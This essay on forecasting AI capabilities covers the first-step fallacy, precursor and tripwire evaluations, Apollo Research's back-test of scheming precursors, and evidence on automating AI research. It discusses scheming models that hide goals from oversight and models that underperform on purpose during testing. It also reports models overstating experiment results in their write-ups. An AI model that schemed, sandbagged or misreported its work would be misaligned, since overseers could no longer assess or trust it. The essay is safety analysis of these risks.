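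Gains should also carry over to new tasks. Bar-Hillel described a demonstration by a group at Georgetown University that claimed to have fully automatic, high-quality translation. The group had already prepared most of the texts for the machine. When the machine received an only partly prepared text, its output was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical. A 1964 program called STUDENT, which solved algebra problems written in simple English, had a similar weakness. It always took "times" to mean multiplication, so it would have misread "the number of times I went to the movies."

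Finally, every required component should show some progress, because a single missing one can hold back the whole capability. The translation programs of 1960 had no general knowledge of the world, and nobody had a workable plan for supplying it. All three signs therefore indicated that Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of his day.

The signs were better for chess by the late 1960s. Greenblatt's program could already play a complete game well enough to beat an amateur, and faster computers were easing the main obstacle, the number of move sequences to search. This was good evidence of progress toward a chess champion but poor evidence for general intelligence, because the program's skill did not carry over to language or vision. The strength of such evidence therefore depends on the target as well as the method.

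These signs can also lead people to dismiss a method too early. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network, and The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it eventually to walk, talk and be conscious. By 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky had shown that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem. Dreyfus later called the enthusiasm for perceptrons a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy. Yet the perceptron was an early version of the deep networks that now translate languages. Its failure on the tests in 1969 showed that the method could go no further with the data, chips and training techniques then available. Papert's question about a computer with a million times the capacity would have been worth asking about perceptrons too.

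### What Dreyfus got wrong

AI has since done much that Dreyfus thought out of reach, and it has done so on digital computers:

| Task that Dreyfus listed | What AI has done | Did the method of the 1960s lead there? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beat the world champion in 1997 | Largely, through search on much faster computers |
| Go | Beat a leading professional in 2016 | Partly, because search needed trained neural networks |
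| Translating natural languages | Produced translations that rank alongside human ones | No, trained networks replaced hand-written rules |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Became reliable enough for everyday use | No for hand-written rules, but partly for the perceptron |

These results refute his conclusion that such tasks needed a different kind of computer, but not the warning about what people may infer from an early success. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 he predicted, also wrongly, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, explains that Dreyfus's main target was the belief that intelligence consists of handling symbols according to explicit rules. Programs of that kind did run into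 limits in translation and vision, and a different approach overtook them.

The warning applies equally to newer successes, such as when people infer from AI's results on well-specified research tasks that it will soon manage open-ended research. But it does not justify concluding that a goal is unreachable because one method has stalled. Ten years of disappointing translation programs were good evidence about the methods of those years, but Dreyfus treated them as evidence about every digital computer anyone might build.

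## Tests for precursors of dangerous AI capabilities

Several AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when tests show that a dangerous capability is close, so they have to act on a model's early successes without knowing whether that capability will follow. One proposal is to look for what Pistillo and Stix call *precursory capabilities*. These are simpler "but for" skills that a harmful action requires, just as a thief needs locksmithing to empty a vault. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident.

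Pistillo and Stix arrange the skills in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. In the early zones, the model has abilities such as reasoning about itself and about people who can affect it. Further along, it can work out that it would do better if nobody knew its goals, and in the last zones it can hide them even under strong oversight. The later skills depend on the earlier ones, since a model cannot reason about undermining oversight before it can reason that others have power over it.

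Companies had already drawn up partial lists of this kind. Anthropic's precursors to autonomous action included a model gathering resources, copying itself and deceiving people, and OpenAI's list overlapped with Anthropic's. Pistillo and Stix wanted the companies to agree on one set of skills. They also wanted developers to report a precursory capability to government AI safety institutes when they first find it, instead of waiting until the model's release.

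### Why a necessary skill can be a weak sign

Suppose testers examine 100 models, 10 of which will have some dangerous capability in their next version. Those 10 already have three skills that the capability requires, but so do some of the others:

| Necessary skill | Models that have it | Chance that the next version has the capability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95 | 11% | 1.06 |
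| Intermediate | 60 | 17% | 1.8 |
| Advanced | 25 | 40% | 6 |

The basic skill, like a thief's ability to hold a tool, is too common to be strong evidence, so finding it barely changes the initial estimate of 10%. The advanced skill is much better evidence, but it probably appears later and so leaves less time to prepare. No single skill may give a developer both strong evidence and a long lead time.

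The absence of a necessary skill seems to be much stronger evidence, because a model without the skill cannot have the capability. But this applies only to the model tested, since its successor could gain the skill and the capability together. The example rules this out by assuming that the 10 models already have all three skills, which real developers cannot assume.

### What a precursor test assumes

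Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how developers use precursors to judge whether further development is safe. Developers work out how a future model could cause harm and which skills would appear first. They then design *proxy tasks* to measure those skills and try to get the current model to do them. If it succeeds, they stop until they have taken sufficient precautions, and if it fails, they carry on. Carrying on is safe only if several assumptions hold, including these four:

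| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The proxy task is a good measure of the precursor | A model has the skill but fails the task for another reason |
| The dangerous capability requires the precursor | A model finds a route that does not need it |
| Testers bring out the model's full ability | Someone else gets a better performance from the same model |
| The gap between precursor and capability is long enough | The capability arrives before the next test |

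The third assumption concerns *elicitation*, the effort (prompting, tools, extra training) that testers make to get a model's best performance. To assess the risk of misuse by people, testers only need to do better than attackers would, and they have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. To assess the risk of a model acting on its own, they would need to get close to the limit of what it can do, and it might deliberately underperform. Extra training can sometimes counter this, but only for skills that people can already demonstrate.

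It is easy to argue that some precursors are necessary. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden flaw. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a good general method for working out which capabilities will come first. They also note that the approach assumes developers have considered every way the next model could cause harm, track changes in data and algorithms as well as computing power, and make accurate forecasts. In 2024, no track record existed to show that their forecasts were accurate.

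If each of the four assumptions in the table independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only 66% of the time. The model might still be safe in the remaining cases, but the test would not have shown it.

A positive result does not depend on adequate elicitation, but it can still be a false alarm, because a model can have a skill that a dangerous capability requires without having the capability itself. A company that halted development whenever a model showed such a skill would halt it constantly. Barnett and Thiergart say little about false alarms because they are mainly concerned with missed warnings.

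### When the warning comes too late

Some safety policies refer to the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability as a "safety buffer". If the gap is three months and a company tests every six months, there is only a 50% chance that any test falls within it. If the gap is eight months, at least one test will, but it may leave as little as two months to prepare. In the worst case,

lead time = gap − interval between tests.

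More frequent testing helps only if there is a gap between when a model shows the precursors and when it gains the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that better elicitation can close this gap even when the model has not changed. A model can also learn skills from material in its prompt, so one that has some parts of a dangerous capability might acquire the rest, and one that narrowly fails every component test might improve enough to pass them all. Testers who examined the model before release would then have seen no warning.

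Discovering a dangerous capability late does less damage if the main risk is misuse, because a developer who finds it before release can withhold the model, provided nobody steals it. But if the model itself might act against its developers, training it and using it internally could already be dangerous. Lead time therefore matters most for autonomous models, for which the assumptions are also hardest to justify.

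Barnett and Thiergart conclude that precursor tests cannot reliably forecast what future models will do. This is a strong objection to using the tests as a guarantee of safety, but they can still be useful evidence. How useful a test is depends on how accurate its past predictions have been.

### Apollo Research's back-test

Pistillo and Stix worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) back-tests the organisation's own precursor tests. Apollo built these in May 2024 to measure reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what someone else knows, two abilities that scheming seems to require. In December 2024 it published direct tests of scheming, in which a model has a goal and discovers that its developers or users want something else. Each test had easy, medium and hard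 versions, and the easier ones gave the model more help.

Apollo Research ran 22 models through both sets, 100 times on each test. It first compared the scores with a measure of the models' general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the direct tests. The correlation for the direct tests fell just short of statistical significance, which requires about 0.42 with 22 models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.7. Apollo Research suggests that the direct tests correlated less with general ability because they also measure *propensity*, how inclined a model is to scheme.

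These two correlations suggest one reason the precursor tests might predict poorly. If the precursor and scheming tests had only general ability in common, the expected correlation between their scores would be 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34. Precursor scores would then account for only about 11% of the variation in scheming scores, and a forecaster would do better to use the general measure alone.

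Apollo Research then looked for warning thresholds that would have worked. With a good threshold, an evaluator could say, for example, that no model scoring below 30% on the precursors scores above 10% on scheming. Apollo Research tried every pairing of 10 precursor thresholds and 10 scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some combinations missed few models, but often for trivial reasons, such as a scheming threshold as high as 85%. Many of the more useful combinations missed models they should have caught. Linear predictions of scheming scores from precursor scores were also poor. Apollo Research rated the predictive power of the precursor scores as low to medium and clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

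The easy versions of the precursor tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. If a precursor comes first, models should do better on it than on the target capability. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. The hard versions usually depended on a single unexpected insight, and even very capable models scored zero without it. If a test is harder than the target capability, models will usually pass it only after they have that capability, which is too late for a warning.

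This failure probably reflects a flaw in the proxy, and scheming may well require the underlying skills. A model that can reason about itself may still fail a puzzle that requires both that reasoning and a lucky guess. But whatever the reason, a company relying on the test would still miss the model.

Apollo Research calls the work a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and advises against drawing broad conclusions from it. Both sets of tests were small and had known flaws. The direct tests did not separate ability from propensity, so even a good test of ability might have predicted their results poorly. But the researchers chose their thresholds and comparisons after seeing the results, so a real forecast would probably have done worse. The back-test also compares models with one another and does not check whether a precursor in one model predicts scheming in its successor, so it is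 weak evidence about lead time.

Even with these limits, the result is a problem for the proposal in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) that all companies should adopt a standard list of precursory capabilities as triggers for safeguards. The list would replace vague thresholds, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" in making weapons, which companies can interpret differently. Pistillo considers the objections that the list would be incomplete, that experts might not agree on it, and that it would quickly go out of date. International standards typically take about three years to develop. Pistillo replies that companies could start with the skills they already agree on and leave the formal standard for later.

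But experts can agree on a precursor that turns out to predict poorly. Few would dispute that a model must be able to reason about itself before it can scheme, and Pistillo and Stix put that ability near the start of their path. Yet Apollo Research's tests of that ability, and of the ability to track what others know, were poor predictors. A standard list would need evidence from back-tests as well as expert agreement.

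### Predicting from tasks that models have mastered

Another way to anticipate a capability is to study how models do easier tasks. A benchmark is *saturated* when several models score close to 100% and their scores no longer show which is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether the models' transcripts, the full records of how they solved each task, can still show which model is better.

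The researchers grouped past models by the half-year in which they were released. They used one half-year's models, whose abilities they knew, to predict the abilities of the next half-year's models. The prediction methods could use only correct solutions to tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. They then measured the new models' true ability on the remaining, harder tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

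The best method used an AI judge to compare two models' solutions at a time. For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That baseline was easy to beat. Every new model had solved all the visible tasks, so the scores could not distinguish them, and the baseline gave each one the average ability of the previous half-year's models. This amounts to forecasting no progress, and extending the trend might have worked much better. Still, three other ways of using the transcripts, such as measuring their length and style, had errors of 0.86 to 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall. This suggests that the judge's comparisons captured information the other methods missed.

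The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, its average squared error in mathematics was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the researchers' scale of ability. On the simplest scale of this type, an underestimate that large means that a model given an even chance of solving a task would actually solve it 89% to 95% of the time. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the average squared error, to 3.37, so the extra text was only part of the problem.

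In the main tests, the judge's error did not grow as the gap in ability between new and older models widened. The judge could therefore handle models that were better than any it had seen, but not models that worked in a new way. Howe's rule for predicting when copying would appear also failed after a change in the training procedure. This is a serious limitation for safety because a new training method is also a likely cause of a sudden gain in dangerous capabilities.

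The direction of the error makes it worse, because a company relying on the judge would have been falsely reassured. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating the worst case. A developer should therefore check how any such method would have performed in early 2025, as well as its average record, before relying on it.

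### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is an example of a company policy with early warning built in. Its main thresholds are *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets *alert thresholds* slightly below these levels, so that a model should cross one if it, or a later version, might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

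When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google first assesses how close the model is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. The plan usually includes safeguards, but the full safeguards are not automatic. If the risk is acceptable and the critical level still seems distant, the plan may only change the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to limit the burden of a false alarm. But Google itself decides whether an alarm was false, so it could also use this option to put off an expensive response.

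According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. This could happen whether the alert threshold is well placed or set far too low. The only way to find out which is to see how long later models take to reach the critical level.

In April 2026 Google added *tracked capability levels*, which mark risks that already need attention but would cause significant rather than severe harm. They differ from alert thresholds, which warn that a critical level may be near. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post Google updated when it made the change, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. Google applies safeguards in proportion to the harm.

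Google has tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for models that might undermine human control. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches the tracked level for undermining human control if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out significant harm. These abilities resemble those Pistillo and Stix place on the path to scheming. But Google does not need to show that they lead to something worse, because it treats the abilities themselves as a reason for safeguards. Precursors that are harmful on their own are much easier to build into a policy than harmless ones, since acting on them is worthwhile even if the larger danger never arrives.

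All of these thresholds depend on elicitation. An alert threshold set 10 points below the critical level gives no warning if better tools can raise a model's score by 20 points. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting a model's dangerous abilities than its own testers do, and says that evaluations must therefore be conservative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version of the policy, objected that Google had not justified its belief that the tests were comprehensive enough.

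### Tripwires and the hardest feasible tests

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) starts with a dangerous capability and works backward to a test for it. A *tripwire* is a capability dangerous enough to require strong and possibly expensive safeguards. He pairs each one with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so.

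One tripwire is the ability to guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. In the limit eval, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. The laboratory trial with 153 participants was a step toward such an eval. In the limit eval for cyberattacks, professionals would use the model to try to break into organisations that had agreed to take part.

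Karnofsky observes that the safety policies of 2024 mostly relied on much easier tests, such as answering questions about weapons. Failing such a test was reassuring, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser. But answering them is still far from guiding an amateur to success, so once most models pass, the tests provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger.

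Cheap tests can screen out models before the limit eval. Each should measure something a model needs to pass the limit eval, so that a model that fails the cheap test would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. Suppose a cheap test costs 1 unit and a limit eval costs 50. Running the limit eval on 20 models would cost 1,000 units. Running the cheap test on all 20, and the limit eval only on the four that pass, would cost 20 + 4 × 50 = 220 units.

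Using a precursor test to decide which models get the limit eval is worthwhile only if the test rarely fails a capable model. If it fails one in ten capable models, those models will never reach the limit eval. Apollo Research's precursor tests looked demanding, but their difficulty would have made them terrible for this purpose. A screening test should be easy enough that any model with the dangerous capability would pass it, even if many harmless models pass too.

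A model that passes a limit eval may still lack the dangerous capability, because a controlled test differs from the real world. But no harder practical test remains, so Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. He accepts some false alarms because the tripwires cover disasters that could cost tens of billions of dollars or more. He would not use a tripwire for risks that have cheap safeguards, since developers can add those as soon as the risk becomes somewhat plausible.

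### Measuring the target or its precursors

After its back-test, Apollo Research recommended trying to build a test of the target capability before building one for a precursor. A direct test does not depend on the precursor being necessary or appearing first. However, it still needs good elicitation and a realistic task. Some capabilities are too dangerous to test in full, and a limit eval with human participants is slow and expensive.

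The main drawback of a direct pass-or-fail test is that it gives no warning until the capability has arrived. Apollo Research's easy versions suggest testing the target capability itself with varying amounts of help. If successive models need ten, six and three hints to complete a dangerous task, the trend is a warning even though all three fail without help. Such a test also measures whether a model can combine the necessary skills, which separate tests of each skill would not measure.

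The trend can still mislead because some hints matter more than others. The last hint may supply the insight that models lack, and succeeding without it may be harder than succeeding without all the others. Many models that did well on Apollo Research's easier versions scored zero on the hard ones. Testers should therefore record both how many hints a model still needs and which ones.

Tests of separate skills are still useful as screens that take few resources, and for capabilities that nobody can safely test, even with substitutes. They may also give an earlier warning if the necessary skills appear well before a model can do the whole task with help. Back-tests should check whether they do, and should include models that never gain the capability. Howe also says developers should revalidate a warning test after any change in training that could affect when the capability appears.

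AI that speeds up AI research is unusual because developers can observe the capability in their own work as it develops. Google says that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this use of its models than it does. Google may therefore judge how close the capability is from its own rate of progress as well as from tests. Anthropic declared its threshold for this capability met in November 2026.

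## Evidence that AI is approaching the automation of AI research

Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI speeds up research that people still direct. A more demanding capability is AI that does AI research without people, which nobody has built. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as a system that could plausibly build its own successor, and puts the chance of it arriving by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by that date at a little under 30%, almost double its author's earlier estimate. Raising the lower estimate to 60% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5.

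AI research has at least five components, and they differ in how soon anyone can tell whether the work was good:

| Component | What it involves | When the result becomes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and fixing the code that trains and tests models | Minutes to hours |
| Running experiments | Launching training runs, watching them, recovering from failures | Hours to days |
| Choosing experiments | Deciding what to try next on a given problem | After the experiment |
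| Judging results | Telling a real and important improvement from noise or error | Often only when others repeat the work or build on it |
| Finding new methods | Choosing a problem and inventing an approach that beats the known ones | Months or years |

AI companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. This method is harder to apply to work like choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Models should therefore improve first at the components near the top of the table, whether or not they ever master those near the bottom. Inferring full automation from success at engineering alone would be a first-step fallacy.

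Few people dispute that AI research could be automated, and there is already a partial example. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Luna is less capable than Sol, so Sol did not build a better successor. It is harder to say whether present progress will lead to full automation, and when.

### Time horizons

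A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

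odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are even. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% success (odds of 4 to 1) only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, and 99% success only on tasks 1/99 as long. With a 27-hour horizon, the tasks at 80% success would take a person just under 7 hours, and those at 99% about 16 minutes.

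A model's chance of success on a task near its horizon can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of similar length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. At the same pace, the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in another nine or ten months.

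Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on this forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that would shift the date of a month-long horizon by only a little over four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

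*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the type of curve METR fits. This is partly right, because the curve turns steady gains in the share of tasks solved into exponential growth in the time horizon. But the choice of curve doesn't explain why those gains were steady. If models had stopped solving longer tasks, the horizon would have stopped growing.

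The more serious problem is that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. METR also compares its tasks to work for a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knows a project can often do the same work faster. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, which it can't show. The trend is strong evidence about when AI will be able to do most of the engineering, but weak evidence about how AI would get from there to doing research without people.

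### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

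The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Only 19 tasks were estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The 27-hour time horizon that METR reported in November is close to Cotra's original median, well below her revised guess, and well within the range she gave in January. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks by then, and she had expected METR to struggle to measure horizons of 100 hours at all. Still, the episode is a reason not to change a forecast too much after one noisy result.

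Cotra also asked whether very long horizons are necessary. Most long projects consist of many shorter tasks, which is how large teams can work on them. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a project and hand out the pieces to others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. If it did work, agents could complete software projects of any size sooner than the trend in horizons suggests.

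### Real research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well the company's agents did on work that its researchers actually gave them, rather than on tasks invented for a benchmark. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

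People still chose the work and stepped in when needed. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. It adds that OpenAI's success charts exclude uncertain outcomes. If a fifth of outcomes were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% could correspond to a real rate of 37% to 57%.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures contradict the benchmark trend. He compared models' 80% horizons on real work (the length of task they complete with 80% reliability) with estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By his account, OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

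The gap is much smaller at 50% reliability. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Agents often seem to fail real tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions. Some tasks may be impossible as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

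OpenAI's figures also imply fast growth. The odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.85 between March and October. If β is 1, the horizon grew 2.9-fold in those seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. Naam finds that between June and October the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than forecasts implied. Both findings could be true if agents are getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

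This is better evidence that agents can do useful parts of research than a benchmark would be, because the work was real. It is only moderate evidence about timing, since researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. OpenAI also had no comparison group, so the record number of experiments per active researcher in August may partly reflect an increase in available computing power.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A single task with a clear score provides little evidence about the later components, but random assignment makes it much more likely that the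 better model caused the gain.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the choice of experiments from the engineering. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results but cannot write or run code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the coding. Each tested model has 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it can on a problem such as curating training data or modelling human preferences.

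The team recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight unpublished tasks, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. The main measure was

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time,

with both times taken to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

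Efficiency of this kind had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before then. But the models' final scores relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models were reaching expert-level results much sooner, but they were not surpassing them at a faster rate. Efficiency matters most for replacing existing research work, while the final score is probably the better guide to whether AI will find things that people would not.

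The choice between these measures greatly affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into the AI Futures Model, a model for predicting AI progress, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call the substitution naive. The steadier trend in final scores would give much less reason to move the date.

TasteVal is fairly strong evidence that the difficulty of choosing experiments can be overcome. But it gave the models the problems to solve, and its tasks were designed to give quick feedback. A model that is good at choosing the next experiment when it can see a score may still be poor at deciding which problem deserves a year of work.

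### Doubled progress at Anthropic

Tests of separate components cannot show their combined effect, so METR tried to measure it by studying a company's whole research process. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

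Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures below. They are based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
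| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| One commenter's reading, a single jump plus faster growth | 1.63 times |

The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform*, where dprkay (2026) suggests that Mythos, a new family of larger models, produced a one-time jump and that progress then sped up moderately. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. The distinction matters for timing because a jump may not happen again.

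METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Other factors can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, seemingly due to the introduction of reasoning models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, and Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. A finding that goes against the investigators' expectations deserves some extra weight. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible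 interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the uncertainty.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, tried to work out how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Model capabilities depend on better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of earlier progress, and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires 3² = 9 times as much effective labour.

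Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour multiplier of four to nine. Because good ideas get harder to find, she thinks the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12, but METR (2026) had warned in May that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Her result also depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in overall progress. If overall progress was 1.4 times as fast, the same method gives algorithms improving 1.8 times as fast and a labour multiplier of only about 3.2.

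METR's finding is the strongest evidence on timing, because it concerns the pace of real progress rather than a sign that might predict it. It is weaker evidence on whether AI could do research without people, because Anthropic's researchers still chose directions and rejected bad ideas. If AI lacks an ability that research requires, that gap could have gone unnoticed while people filled it.

### Weak judgment and borrowed ideas

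In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. The target was a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it.

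This is fairly strong evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not reliably find new methods. However, Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Many researchers presumably tried other ideas that failed, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short. The test covered only one method, and a better set-up could have helped the models. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that changing how much of its earlier work GPT-5.6 Sol could see raised its score on one reasoning test from 13.3% to 38.3%.

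Prime Intellect, an AI company, had similar results when it let agents without internet access improve a training process. Newer models were better at choosing experiments, carrying them out carefully and interpreting noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. Much human research also recombines known ideas, so AI could still make ordinary progress this way, but it is unclear where the next major change of approach would come from.

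Agents also struggle when nobody can score their work quickly. CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, gave agents unpublished research questions that human researchers had already worked on, and asked those researchers to grade the agents' papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers rejected the papers. The CRUX team had recorded its predictions beforehand, which makes the test fairer. But there were only two questions, and researchers may grade rival answers to their own questions harshly.

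METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on so few pairs, so the best model barely did better than chance.

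Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan build a broader argument on results of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, years of progress on checkable tasks may be weak evidence of progress on open-ended ones.

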